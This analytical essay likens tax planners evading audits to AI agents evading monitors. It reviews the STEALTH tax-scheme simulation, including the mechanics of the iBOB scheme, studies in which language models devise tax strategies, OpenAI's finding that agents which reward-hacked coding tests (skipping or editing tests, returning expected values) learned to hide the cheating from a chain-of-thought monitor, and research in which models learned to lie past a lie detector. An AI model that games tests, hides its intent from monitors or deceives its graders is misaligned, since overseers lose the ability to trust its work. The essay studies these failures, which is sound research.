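Louis Kaplow, in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes rules from standards by whether officials work out what the law requires before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard. A rule costs more to write but less to apply, so rules suit common situations and standards suit rare ones.

David Weisbach argues in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that tax planning upsets this calculation. A simple tax rule gives the wrong answer in some unusual cases. This would matter little if the cases stayed unusual, but planners look for them and make them common. Legislators then add rules for these cases, and planners look for gaps in the new rules. A standard for abusive cases can stop this cycle and let the ordinary rules stay simple.

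Part of the argument is that planners can't tell which feature to change. Suppose a scheme saves £100 in tax and has three suspicious features, each of which costs £10 to remove. Under a fixed rule against one of them, the planner removes it and keeps £90. Under a standard with the British penalty, a taxpayer who loses pays the £100 of tax plus a £60 penalty. If HMRC always finds the scheme and a judge rejects it with probability q, the average gain is 100 − 160q, less the cost of changes. Assume that q starts at 85% and falls by 25 percentage points for each feature removed.

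| Features removed | Chance of rejection | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | −£36 |
| 1 | 60% | −£6 |
| 2 | 35% | £24 |
| 3 | 10% | £54 |

The planner can remove all three features without knowing which matters most. The standard cuts the gain from £90 to £54 and triples the spending on appearances, but the scheme still goes ahead. The penalty even increases the incentive to adapt, because removing a feature is now worth £40 instead of £25.

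The result changes if the planner can't remove one of the features without losing the tax saving. One such feature is the gap between a large tax loss and a small real loss. If that gap alone keeps the chance of rejection above 62.5%, no change to the other features will make the scheme profitable. Whether judges give enough weight to the tax result therefore seems more important than the uncertainty itself. The 2022 opinion suggests they may not, since the panel accepted loans that plainly defeated the purpose of the tax charge.

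Weisbach's case is stronger on timing, because a standard can reduce the value of a scheme before officials have heard of it. Legislators who discover a gap usually close it only for the future, as Parliament did with the chains of loans in October 2024. People who had already used the gap could keep their savings unless another rule caught them. But the panel could judge Mr X's 2015 arrangement in 2020 under a standard that already applied when he made it. The British Act also lets HMRC use one opinion against other taxpayers with equivalent arrangements, which helps when a promoter has sold the same scheme many times.

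This advantage shrinks as decisions accumulate because, as Kaplow recognised, precedents can turn a standard into something like a rule. The Canadian penalty exception and BKL's account of the 2022 opinion show how this can happen. Judges could remain unpredictable by deciding similar cases differently, but that would be unfair to the taxpayers in those cases. Yet consistent decisions need not make planning easy. If judges consistently ask whether a taxpayer really suffered the loss claimed, an adviser can predict the question but cannot satisfy it without a real loss.

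### What uncertainty costs honest taxpayers

A business owner with good commercial reasons may also have to guess how a judge will apply a standard. The trial judge in Springer's case thought all eight matters pointed away from a tax purpose and called the tax authority's view of what would otherwise have happened "against all reason". The appeal judges upheld his result for 2012 and reversed it for 2013. An adviser can't promise a client much certainty if two courts can disagree about the same letters and payments.

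The Canadian amendments may add to this problem. Doane Grant Thornton's *Significant changes to GAAR* warns that even a transaction carried out primarily for genuine reasons can now count as an avoidance transaction. Tax Journal raises a similar concern that the British rule on company loans might catch commercial arrangements by accident, because its "main purpose" test is hard to apply.

Macrae reports in *Navigating the whole new world of Part IVA disputes involving trusts* that the Australian tax authority now challenges arrangements that people used to consider low risk. Macrae advises taxpayers with legitimate commercial aims to keep strong evidence of them. Gathering that evidence makes an honest transaction more expensive.

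Britain's double reasonableness test reduces this burden by giving the taxpayer the benefit of reasonable doubt. It also leaves more room for aggressive planning, because a scheme only has to look defensible. Canada's lower threshold catches more of these schemes but brings more honest transactions under scrutiny. The Canadian Act's new preamble describes a balance between protecting the tax base and giving taxpayers the certainty they need, and leaves judges to find it in each case.

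### The panel's record

By August 2022 HMRC had made nearly two dozen referrals to the panel and lost only the case about group loans, according to BKL. That is a success rate of about 95%, but HMRC chooses the cases and has little reason to refer one it expects to lose. Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) found that at least 80% of the 19 published opinions concerned contrived employment schemes. HMRC publishes only the opinions it can anonymise. The record shows that the panel consistently rejects one crude type of scheme, but it gives little idea of how often a better-designed one would succeed.

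It is also weak evidence of deterrence. The panel's first published opinion, in 2017, rejected a scheme that rewarded employees with gold bullion. In September 2026, Taxation (2026) reported new opinions against disguised pay for people employed through an umbrella company, a firm that employs workers on behalf of the businesses using them. Employment schemes were therefore still reaching the panel nine years later, although some may have been several years old by then, as Mr X's was. Promoters who collect their fees upfront may also care less than their customers about the result.

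Counting HMRC's public warnings about avoidance schemes has a similar weakness. Goodall (2017), in *Tax panel's opinion reinforces anti-avoidance regime*, counted 18 new warnings since the GAAR took effect and thought it too early to judge whether the rule deterred anyone. More warnings could mean more schemes or more vigilant officials, and nobody can count the schemes that advisers considered and dropped. Random audits of similar taxpayers before and after 2013 would be better evidence, because HMRC would not have chosen the cases for looking suspicious.

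## A simulation in which tax schemes and audit score sheets evolve together

Unlike a tax authority, researchers who run a simulation can see every scheme it tries. In *Detecting tax evasion*, Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) describe STEALTH, a simulation they built at MIT and the research organisation MITRE. It searches for profitable tax schemes and for ways of choosing what to audit, and each search responds to the other. It uses a small model of American partnership tax law and no taxpayer data.

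The researchers wanted to anticipate how tax schemes change once they are detected or disallowed, a pattern tax inspectors know well. After the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) learned to detect a shelter called BOSS, promoters moved to a variant, "Son of BOSS", which the new audits missed. Similarly, after an IRS notice disallowed the benefits of the Distressed Asset Debt scheme, a nearly identical scheme appeared that used trusts instead of partnerships (Rosen, Hemberg and colleagues, 2015, *Computer Aided Tax Evasion Policy Analysis*).

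### Schemes, score sheets and fitness

A scheme in STEALTH is a sequence of transactions. In each transaction, two parties exchange two assets, such as a hotel for cash. The program checks that each party owns the asset it is trading, transfers the assets, adjusts their values for tax purposes and calculates any taxable gain or loss.

An audit score sheet lists suspicious events and gives each one a weight. The weights must sum to one because auditors have limited resources. The program calculates a scheme's audit score, s, by multiplying each event's weight by the number of times it occurs and adding the results. If three events have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a scheme that contains only the first and third, once each, scores 0.7. The researchers interpret s as the likelihood of an audit, although a scheme that repeats an event often enough could score more than one.

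The events can come from published rules. The researchers derive three events from a 2004 amendment on partnerships: someone sells a partnership share for a taxable asset, the partnership has not chosen to adjust its tax values, and the seller's built-in loss exceeds $250,000. A score sheet can also weight combinations of these events, for a total of seven rows.

A scheme's fitness is d(1 − s), where d is the loss the taxpayer can deduct and s is the scheme's audit score. With d = $100 and s = 0.7, the fitness is $30, the average benefit if an audit always cancels the deduction. The auditor's fitness is the negative of the scheme's. Neither formula includes a penalty or the scheme's fees, so a taxpayer in the model can lose money by trying a scheme only if s exceeds one.

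STEALTH improves both sides with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with one population of schemes and one of score sheets, then repeats these steps, each round being a generation:

1. Calculate the fitness of each scheme against half of the score sheets, and of each score sheet against half of the schemes.
2. Select parents by comparing two candidates at a time and keeping the fitter one.
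3. Combine pairs of parents with a probability of 70%, and change each number in the offspring with a probability of 10%.
4. Replace the old populations with the new ones.

The numbers in the third step encode the transactions. The model has five parties, numbered 0 to 4, and the program picks one by dividing a number by five and taking the remainder. In the researchers' example, 11 leaves a remainder of 1, so the seller is a partnership called NewCo, and 10 leaves 0, so the buyer is Mr Brown. Changing 11 to 12 would make Mr Jones the seller, and the transaction would fail the ownership check if he did not own the asset. Most random changes are probably useless in this way, but the few that raise fitness spread because the schemes that carry them become parents more often.

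### A hotel and an unpaid note

The experiments use a known scheme called Installment Sale Bogus Optional Basis (iBOB). The scheme depends on an asset's basis, which is roughly what the owner paid for it, with later adjustments. The taxable gain on a sale is the price minus the basis.

NewCo, a partnership, owns a hotel worth $200. Another partnership, JonesCo, owns 99% of NewCo, and Mr Jones owns 99% of JonesCo. JonesCo's share of the hotel is worth $198 and has a basis of $119. Partnerships pass their gains to their owners instead of paying tax themselves, so if NewCo sold the hotel, Mr Jones would have a taxable gain of $79.

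Mr Jones also controls a third partnership, FamilyTrust. Before the sale, FamilyTrust buys JonesCo's share of NewCo for a promissory note of $198. Section 754 of the tax code lets a partnership adjust the basis of its assets when someone buys a share in it, so the basis of FamilyTrust's part of the hotel rises to $198. NewCo then sells the hotel to Mr Brown for $200. FamilyTrust's part of the price is $198, the same as its basis, so it has no gain. Tax on the note is due only when FamilyTrust pays the note, and Mr Jones never intends that to happen.

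A judge could disregard the sale of the share under the economic substance doctrine because Mr Jones is on both sides of it, but STEALTH applies only mechanical tax rules and a score sheet.

The model contains other ways to remove the same gain. NewCo can exchange the hotel itself for a note, or a partnership share can pass between two parties when one owns part of the other, directly or through a third. Auditors would find these transactions suspicious, so the researchers gave each its own item on the score sheet. The iBOB scheme differs from them slightly and so avoids those items. Its note pays for a partnership share instead of the hotel, and JonesCo and FamilyTrust have the same owner but neither owns part of the other.

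### With and without an item for iBOB

Hemberg and colleagues ran each of their three main experiments 100 times, for 100 generations, with 100 schemes and 100 score sheets. In the first experiment, the score sheets had no item for the iBOB scheme. The scheme emerged in 34% of the runs and spread through the population. The weights on the score sheets then stopped changing, because no change could reduce iBOB's fitness.

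In those runs, the schemes first converged on the flagged transactions, and iBOB became dominant only after the score sheets had evolved to catch them. Both kinds of scheme cut Mr Jones's immediate tax to zero, so iBOB's advantage came entirely from the audit score, because it lacked the flagged feature.

In most of the other runs, a flagged scheme became common early and the score sheets kept its fitness low. In the remaining runs, schemes and score sheets kept overtaking each other until the end. The researchers expect most runs to reach iBOB eventually, since it is the only stable outcome when no item on the score sheets covers it. That seems right within the model, but a generation does not correspond to any length of real time, so the 34% is little evidence of how quickly real planners find a gap.

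For the second experiment, the researchers added an item for iBOB, so the score sheet now covered every transaction that could produce a large tax benefit. The schemes' fitness stayed at its minimum, and the average weights stayed near their starting value of 0.25 each. That minimum may be above zero, since under the formula a scheme that triggers one item once at a weight of 0.25 keeps three-quarters of its benefit. But no other scheme did better, so selection did not shift the population toward a different one.

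The score sheets' success depended on whether their list of items was complete. In the first experiment, they failed to stop iBOB even though the weights could change freely. In the second, they worked although the weights hardly changed. A tax authority that responds to new schemes only by shifting attention among its existing indicators would have the same problem as the auditor in the first experiment.

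### One weight forced to zero

In the third experiment the score sheet still had all four items, but the program set the lowest weight to zero, so at least one scheme always went undetected. Schemes and score sheets now evolved in cycles. An unwatched scheme spread quickly, the score sheets slowly shifted weight towards it, and another scheme then went unwatched.

A simplified calculation shows why one zero weight matters so much. Suppose each of four schemes removes a gain of $79, which serves as d, and triggers a different item once. With weights of 0.25, every scheme has a fitness of $59.25. If one weight is zero and the others are one-third each, three schemes have a fitness of $52.67 and the fourth has the full $79. The average is still $59.25, so the zero weight would not hurt the auditor if taxpayers stayed evenly spread across the schemes, but they can all move to the fourth.

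The researchers say they designed this experiment to produce lasting cycles. They justified the extra constraint on the grounds that audit resources are limited, but the requirement that the weights sum to one already reflected that limit, and the second experiment settled down under that requirement alone. A real authority with a small budget can also give every known scheme a little attention, or audit some returns at random, instead of ignoring one scheme. The experiment therefore shows what happens if a blind spot exists and moves, but it isn't evidence that there must be one.

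Hemberg has since described the idea behind the work as that of adversaries who never reach an equilibrium. Woods (2026), in *Teaching AI to Think Like a Cyber Adversary*, quotes him as saying that people facing a changed tax law "will find new ways of avoiding paying tax". The simulation, however, did reach an equilibrium in the second experiment and in the runs of the first that found iBOB, though his claim may well be true of tax planners. Hemberg and colleagues also call the endless contest a primary assumption of their model, so the cycles are not independent evidence for it.

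The researchers also claim that the slower response of the score sheets resembles real audits. This is plausible, since inspectors usually learn of a scheme after people have used it, but the researchers don't compare the simulation with any audit records.

### A longer chain of partnerships

The researchers also tested whether the search could find a version of iBOB in a more complicated group. They put two more partnerships, FunCo and LQNH, between NewCo and the hotel, so that LQNH owned the hotel directly. They increased the population to 500 and fixed the audit weights, again without an item for iBOB.

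All 100 runs found a scheme in which FamilyTrust buys FunCo's share of LQNH with a promissory note, which raises the hotel's tax basis and removes the gain. None found the version in which FamilyTrust buys NewCo's share of FunCo, one level higher. That version saves no tax because the section 754 adjustment applies only to assets the partnership owns directly.

The search could therefore distinguish a scheme that works from one that only looks similar. The rise from 34% to 100% is harder to interpret, because the researchers changed the ownership structure, the population size and the auditor's behaviour at the same time. They had also predicted both versions beforehand. The result shows that STEALTH can apply a known trick to a new structure, which is useful to an inspector facing dozens of tiers of partnerships, but it doesn't show that STEALTH can invent a scheme.

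### What a closed space leaves out

The score sheet in the second experiment is a fixed set of indicators that stayed useful as schemes adapted to it, because the set of possible schemes was fixed too. The rules for building transactions allow five parties, one hotel, 99% shares in three partnerships, and cash or notes in three amounts. That gives 2,500 possible transactions and about 6 million ordered pairs, many of them impossible because a party doesn't own the asset. The iBOB scheme is one kind of pair. There are enough pairs to need a search, but the researchers could work out in advance which kinds of transaction would remove the gain.

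A real planner can go beyond such a list. The promoters of the Distressed Asset Debt scheme replaced partnerships with trusts, whereas no sequence of transactions in STEALTH creates a new kind of entity. Even the "FamilyTrust" in the model is a partnership. The researchers could also write an item for iBOB because they already knew about the scheme, but a tax authority usually has to discover a scheme first.

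Another gap in the formula is that it rewards score sheets for catching transactions with unusually low taxable gains, whether or not the taxpayer's economic position justifies them. Someone who really paid $198 for the share in NewCo would have the same basis as FamilyTrust and report the same zero gain. This gap matters more for judges than for inspectors, because the whole dispute in a case like *Scottish Provident* was about whether the taxpayer's economic position justified the tax result.

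Hemberg and colleagues acknowledge that STEALTH has a "very simplified view" of transactions, audits and the law. They had to restrict the possible transactions to help the search find good schemes, and they describe this as both a way to add expert knowledge and a weakness. If the score sheets become too tough, every scheme has almost the same low fitness, so differences in fitness can't guide the search. They had not tested how sensitive the results were to their settings or to uncertain asset values, and they still hoped to compare the schemes with tax returns and ask experts about them.

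*Simulating tax evasion using agent based modelling And evolutionary search* (2014) describes a predecessor of this simulation that searched only for the transactions that left the most tax unpaid, and found iBOB and Son of BOSS. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices* (Hemberg, Moskal and colleagues, 2025) uses another simulation to compare adaptation by one side with adaptation by both. When only one side adapts, its performance peaks higher and stays high for longer than when both do. A score sheet that never changes gives taxpayers this advantage, unless it covers everything.

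### Language models as planner and auditor

Bhattacharya's (2025) MIT master's thesis, *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, replaces the random changes with two large language models. One acts as a tax planner and proposes transactions that reduce both tax and suspicion. The other acts as an auditor and writes patterns for detecting them. The planner consistently found iBOB, as well as some variants more effective than those previously known. The auditor's patterns became more targeted and changed with the planner's strategies, and the two sides again oscillated.

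An auditor that can write new patterns improves on one that can only reweight four given items, because it can fill a gap in the list. But the thesis still covers only variants of a single scheme in a model of a tax network. *A Hybrid LLM-Coevolution Framework to Generate Abusive Tax Strategies* (Bhattacharya, Hemberg and O'Reilly, 2026) continues this line of work.

Other researchers have given language models the legal texts themselves. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, question whether simulations like STEALTH can grow much larger, because translating even a few sections of tax law into code takes a lot of effort. They collected 36 known American tax strategies and asked language models to analyse them and devise others. Each strategy in the collection took an expert at least nine hours to write up and verify. One model, o1-preview, produced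 a strategy that worked and appeared to be new, but no model did so consistently.

The models were worse at recognising strategies that would fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues replaced one step in each strategy so that it could no longer achieve its goals. An expert would have rejected all 36, but OpenAI's o3 accepted 12 as viable, Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted 14 and Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted 20. These models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better. With this many errors, a planner working from the legal text would need a reliable way to check its ideas, such as STEALTH's tax calculator, and someone would then have to translate much more of the law into code.

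## Putting a monitor's verdict into an agent's reward

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI experiments in which agents faced a monitor instead of an audit score sheet. The researchers first used a monitor only to observe an agent in training, and it caught nearly all the cheating they could check. In a second experiment, they made the monitor's verdict part of the agent's reward, and by the end of training the monitor caught almost none of the cheating.

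### Observing without penalising

The agent in the first experiment was one of the most capable reasoning models of its time. During training it found two hacks that worked in nearly all of its programming environments. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. According to OpenAI, each hack spread until the team noticed it and fixed the bugs that allowed it, and the cheating rate then fell sharply.

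Because both hacks depended on specific bugs, the researchers could identify solutions that used a hack without reading any reasoning. They tested solutions with the hack working and again with it disabled. A solution that passed only while the hack worked must have relied on it.

Measured this way, the GPT-4o monitor caught 95% of the runs that contained one of these hacks (its recall) when it read the agent's reasoning and actions, and 60% when it read only the actions. Precision, the share of flagged runs that contained one of these hacks, was similar at 77% and 81%. By this measure, roughly one flag in five was a false alarm, though some of those runs may have contained other kinds of cheating that the check did not cover.

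The 95% recall figure applies to two hacks the developers already knew about, and nobody can calculate recall for undiscovered hacks. The monitor also flagged less common hacks. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on the study, lists several of the agent's hacks. In one, the agent recovered the solution from files accidentally left in the environment. In another, it returned the values the tests expected without doing the work.

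At this stage, the monitor's verdict had no effect on the agent's reward. The agent earned as much for cheating when it stated its plan as when it didn't, so training gave it no incentive to change how it reasoned.

### Rewarding an agent for passing the monitor

The second experiment used a less advanced model and an environment with an easy hack. The agent could edit the tests, despite instructions not to. To identify cheating, the researchers undid the agent's edits and ran the original tests. If a solution passed the edited tests but failed the original ones, the agent had cheated.

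They then compared two ways of training. The baseline agent earned a reward of 1 for passing the edited tests and 0 otherwise. The other agent earned 1 only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor, and 0 otherwise. The monitor could read the agent's chain of thought but not its actions. The researchers restricted it this way to isolate the effect of supervising the reasoning.

The agent trained with the monitor's penalty produced more honest solutions and cheated less than the baseline agent. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero. In the runs the monitor missed, the reasoning read like ordinary work on the problem, with no clear sign of the cheating that followed.

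The researchers knew that the agent was still cheating because they could restore the original tests, but they point out that this check may be impossible in practice. Their agent had partly complied with the penalty and partly adapted to it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted this mixture three years earlier, in a passage that *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes. He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad ones "that are harder to detect".

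### Filtering finished work

A developer can also use a monitor as a filter without putting its verdict into the reward. In rejection sampling, the agent attempts a task and tries again if the monitor flags the attempt. The researchers compared training against the monitor with rejection sampling that allowed up to 32 attempts per task.

For about the first quarter of training, including the monitor in the reward was a clear improvement because it produced a more capable agent that cheated no more than the baseline. Later, the agent began to hide its cheating. Filtering helped little once the baseline agent had trained for a long time, so it was not an easy alternative.

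A filter can work well at one stage and badly at another. Suppose 1,000 runs pass the tests and the agent cheated in 400 of them. A monitor with 95% recall flags 380 of the cheating runs and misses 20. If it raises no false alarms, it accepts the other 620 runs, about 3% of which involve cheating.

That figure depends on how often the agent cheats as well as on the monitor's recall. If the agent cheats in 90% of the runs that pass, the same monitor accepts 45 cheating runs and 100 honest ones, so 31% of the accepted runs are cheating runs. If the agent cheats in 98%, the share is 71%. Drawing 32 samples instead of one makes the monitor more likely to accept at least one, but doesn't change these percentages. The baseline agent cheated more as training went on, which may be why filtering stopped helping.

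### Why repeated selection favours concealment

Filtering doesn't change the agent. If the developers train the agent on the monitor's verdicts, the accepted runs, including the 3% that involve cheating, influence its later behavior. The effect depends on why the monitor missed the cheating.

When a monitor misses runs that contain a hack, it may have missed them by chance. In that case the agent gains nothing it can repeat, because the monitor will probably catch the same behaviour next time. But the missed runs may also have something in common, such as fewer mentions of the hack in the agent's reasoning. If so, the agent can learn to produce more runs of that kind, and the monitor will miss those too.

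The table continues the example under both assumptions. Each round of training makes the agent's next attempts match the mix of runs the monitor accepted in the previous round. Cheating always passes the tests, while honest attempts pass half the time. The figures show the share of accepted runs that involve cheating.

| Round | Monitor misses 5% of cheating at random | Monitor always misses this kind of cheating |
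|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 11.8% |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 21.1% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 34.8% |
| 6 | under 0.01% | 51.6% |

When the misses are random, a cheating run has a 5% chance of earning the reward and an honest attempt has a 50% chance, so cheating quickly dies out. When the misses are systematic, concealed cheating always earns the reward. The ratio of cheating to honest runs therefore doubles each round, and by the sixth round most of the accepted work is dishonest. From the second round on, the monitor flags nothing. Even if only one of the original 20 misses was systematic, it would take five more rounds to reach the same point.

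More generally, if concealed cheating earns the reward with probability u and an honest attempt earns it with probability h, each round multiplies the ratio of concealed cheating to honest attempts by u/h. Concealed cheating therefore spreads when u exceeds h. If honest attempts always passed the tests, the share of concealed cheating in the example would stay at 3.2%. An agent is therefore more likely to end up concealing its cheating if its tasks are hard to do honestly.

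Real reinforcement learning adjusts the agent more gradually than this, but it favors the same runs. Under Baker and colleagues' reward, an honest run and a concealed one both earn 1. The training software strengthens whatever the agent did before earning that 1, including how it worded its reasoning.

This process doesn't require the agent to plan to deceive the monitor, or even to know that there is one. Mr Berry's advisers deliberately built a risk into his scheme, but the agent's training is closer to STEALTH, in which iBOB spread because it happened not to trigger any item on the score sheet. An agent might also plan its concealment, but the outcome would look much the same, so the experiment can't settle whether it did. *The Most Forbidden Technique* also quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who sees no need to suppose that the model is evil. In his view, it found a better way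 to reach its goal by means its developers had not intended.

The size of the penalty probably also mattered. An agent caught cheating earned 0, the same as an agent that tried honestly and failed. On a task the agent could not solve, an honest attempt therefore earned 0, while cheating with a 90% chance of detection earned 0.1 on average. The agent was like a taxpayer who, if caught evading, pays only the tax already due. It had good reason to keep trying the hack on hard tasks, and each attempt could turn up a version that the monitor missed. A score well below 0 for detected cheating might have led the agent to abandon the hack before it found such a version.

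### Conditions that made concealment easy

Concealment was easier in this experiment than in ordinary training, mainly because the monitor could not see the agent's actions. Edits to test files are easy to spot, and a monitor that read them would probably have caught nearly all of this cheating. OpenAI acknowledges that the agent could hack in this way only because the monitor read nothing but its reasoning.

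The hack was also simple. An agent can change a test without much planning, so it could stop mentioning the hack in its chain of thought and still carry it out. If a hack takes pages of calculation, the agent may need to write them down, and a monitor can then read them. The model was not at the frontier either, but it's less clear how a more capable model would behave. It might solve more of its tasks honestly, or it might be better at cheating without written reasoning.

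The amount of concealed cheating is therefore not an estimate of what happens when companies train their best models. The penalty's effect is better judged by comparing the baseline and penalised agents in the second experiment, since they faced the same tasks. The gap between the 95% recall and the near-zero recall doesn't measure that effect, because the two figures come from different agents, hacks and monitors.

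Still, giving the monitor access to actions may not solve the problem on harder tasks. The action-only monitor in the first experiment missed 40% of the instances of two hacks known to the developers. If training makes the reasoning uninformative, a monitor that reads both would have to rely mostly on the actions, and its recall could fall from 95% towards 60%. It could fall further, because the reward would also favour actions that look innocent. A deliberate fault in thousands of lines of code would test this better than an edited test file, but Baker and colleagues did not run that test.

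Hobbhahn concludes that training against a static monitor will probably produce an agent that hides its hacking. *The Most Forbidden Technique* would put less emphasis on "static", because it predicts much the same result for a monitor that changes during training. The experiment used a fixed monitor, so it gives no direct evidence about monitors that change. Later experiments have tried other monitors and penalties, with varied results. Zhou and Tao (2026) conclude in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that developers need a separate check on behaviour even when a monitor's scores are very low.

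### Repairs as a weak form of selection

Developers can also put pressure on an agent's reasoning without scoring it. In the first experiment, the team fixed the bugs behind the two widespread hacks, as a responsible developer would. But Baker and colleagues warn that repairing only the environments where the monitor flags cheating may exert "a very slight evolutionary pressure" on the chain of thought.

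Suppose a set of training environments contains ten loopholes. The agent openly describes eight of them when it uses them, and uses the other two without mentioning them. The monitor flags the eight and the engineers fix them. Although nobody has penalised the agent's reasoning, it can now earn a reward for cheating only through the two loopholes it doesn't mention, so the monitor misses all the remaining cheating.

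This pressure is much weaker than a penalty, because the agent earns the same reward for an unrepaired hack whether it describes the hack or not. The repairs also remove eight real opportunities to cheat. The researchers found no evidence that the effect occurs in practice, but they could not tell whether repairs were pushing the agent towards honest work or towards hacks their monitor could not find. Tax authorities face a similar uncertainty when they close the gaps that inspectors report, because the remaining gaps are the ones inspectors have trouble seeing. Engineers can reduce the problem by also testing the environments for loopholes.

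User feedback can have a similar effect. If a company shows people an agent's reasoning and trains on their ratings, it rewards reasoning that people like to read. Companies may also want to train the reasoning to follow their content policies before they display it. OpenAI proposes leaving the original reasoning alone and having a separate model write a summary for users.

### Leaving the reasoning out of the reward

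OpenAI recommends that developers of frontier reasoning models avoid strong optimization pressure on the chain of thought. It concedes that light pressure can make models more capable and better behaved. But developers would struggle to notice when an agent starts to hide its intent, so they would not know when to stop applying it.

This advice means accepting an agent that cheats more, but it can leave developers with fewer runs that involve cheating. In a hypothetical comparison, two agents each pass the tests in 1,000 runs, and the developers discard any run that a monitor flags. The agent trained without the monitor cheats in 500 runs, and the monitor, which has 95% recall, flags 475 of them. Of the 525 runs the developers keep, 25 (about 5%) involve cheating. The agent trained against the monitor cheats in only 300 runs, but the monitor flags none of them, so the developers keep all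 1,000 runs, and 30% involve cheating.

The second agent produced more good solutions, 700 against 500, so a developer with another way to check the results might prefer it. Without one, the developer can't separate the 700 good solutions from the other 300. The 475 flags on the first agent also show the engineers which loopholes to fix, which is useful even when the agent cheats so often that filtering no longer works.

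Companies can follow the recommendation and still influence the reasoning indirectly. Guan, Wang and colleagues write in *Monitoring Monitorability* that OpenAI does not apply direct pressure to the style or content of the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, but they call this boundary "porous". Training on the final answer can affect the reasoning that precedes it. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method also includes one round of selection based on the reasoning's content. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that an agent may earn rewards more easily if it avoids lines of reasoning that tend to end in undesirable answers. Length limits also affect the reasoning by encouraging the agent to write less.

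Commercial pressure may also work against keeping reasoning readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects companies to find ways to improve performance by letting models reason in a form that people can't read, and he expects most companies to choose performance over readability. *The Most Forbidden Technique* is less certain that the technology will develop this way. It argues that companies have a selfish reason to keep reasoning readable, because customers will pay more for an agent whose work they can trust, perhaps enough to cover a large increase in computing costs. This argument is strongest when customers would notice an agent cheating, and weaker when the harm falls on someone else.

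Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supports the recommendation but doubts that it is enough. A sufficiently capable model that wanted to deceive its developers could leave the deception out of its chain of thought even if nobody had ever penalised it for what it wrote there. Keeping the monitor out of the reward removes one cause of concealment, which Baker and colleagues demonstrated, but offers much less protection against a model that works out for itself that someone is reading its chain of thought.

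## When penalising detected misconduct yields honesty and when it yields concealment

Baker and colleagues tested one monitor and one penalty, and their agent learned to hide its cheating. A more accurate monitor or more cautious training might have produced an honest agent. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) varied such conditions one at a time. One of their models lied in 8% of its answers and another in 93%.

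### A lie detector for the people who grade answers

Companies train language models partly on people's preferences. A labeller compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. A lie can win the comparison if the labeller doesn't notice it. Careful reviewers notice more lies but cost more, so a company might have a detector check every answer and send only the suspicious ones to a careful reviewer.

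Cundy and Gleave simulated this arrangement with about 65,000 questions, each paired with a true answer and a false one. In one example, the model plays a smartphone app whose log records that it recommended unsuitable content to underage users on 1 September. When the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the true answer reports the incident and the false one denies it. Every false answer contradicts information given to the model, so the researchers knew which answer was false.

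The detector uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. Their simulated labeller valued a true answer at 1, an undetected lie at 2 and a detected lie at −1. It usually preferred the answer with the higher value, so it chose an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time. The paper's figure for a detected lie is 5%, although its formula gives about 12%.

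The researchers acknowledge that, with these values, a model does best by lying only when the detector will miss it. Their models that came out honest did so because training had not led them to this strategy.

### How many lies the detector catches

Suppose a model lies without adapting to the detector, whose recall is t. Its lies are worth 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average. When t is above one-third, this is less than the value of a true answer, so the model would do better to tell the truth.

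By contrast, the models that learned by trial and error lied in more than 85% of their answers once the detector's recall fell below about 75%. At 70% recall an average lie is worth −0.1, so these models must have found kinds of lie that the detector tended to miss.

With a recall of 95%, a model trained in the same way lied in only 8% of its answers. This is partly because the language model never learned from the detector directly. The researchers used the labelled pairs to train a reward model, which predicts how much the labeller will like an answer, and the language model learned from those predictions. With 60,000 pairs, a detector with 68% recall misses about 19,000 lies, while one with 91% recall misses about 5,400. Cundy and Gleave suggest that at the higher recall there were too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn from.

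If so, the honesty was fragile. In another experiment, a stronger reward model generally led to more lying at the same recall. The researchers expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, so 90% recall might not be enough for those models. But detectors of this type also become more accurate on larger models. The three model sizes they tested, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, showed no clear trend.

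A company also has a financial reason to accept low recall, because each false alarm leads to an unnecessary review. Raising the share of lies caught from 68% to 91% increased false alarms from 1 to 10 per 1,000 true answers. A company that set its threshold to avoid those nine extra reviews could end up with a model that lies most of the time.

### Learning by trial and error

The models that lied most learned through GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. Cundy and Gleave compared this with DPO, in which the model learns from fixed pairs of answers without generating its own.

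At realistic levels of recall, the DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of their answers, and this share rose only gradually as recall fell. On the paper's figures, a model that lied exactly as often as the labeller preferred lies would lie in 5% of its answers at perfect recall, about 17% at 82% recall and 73% at zero recall. At 82% recall, the DPO model lied in 15%. It seems to have learned how often the labeller preferred lies, but not which lies escaped the detector.

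A tax adviser who could submit a dozen versions of a scheme and see an inspector's score for each would have the same advantage over one who had only a file of old decisions. But companies will be reluctant to replace trial and error with DPO, because DPO usually produces weaker models. Reasoning models like the one in Baker and colleagues' experiment learn by attempting tasks, so training them on a fixed set of examples would be very different.

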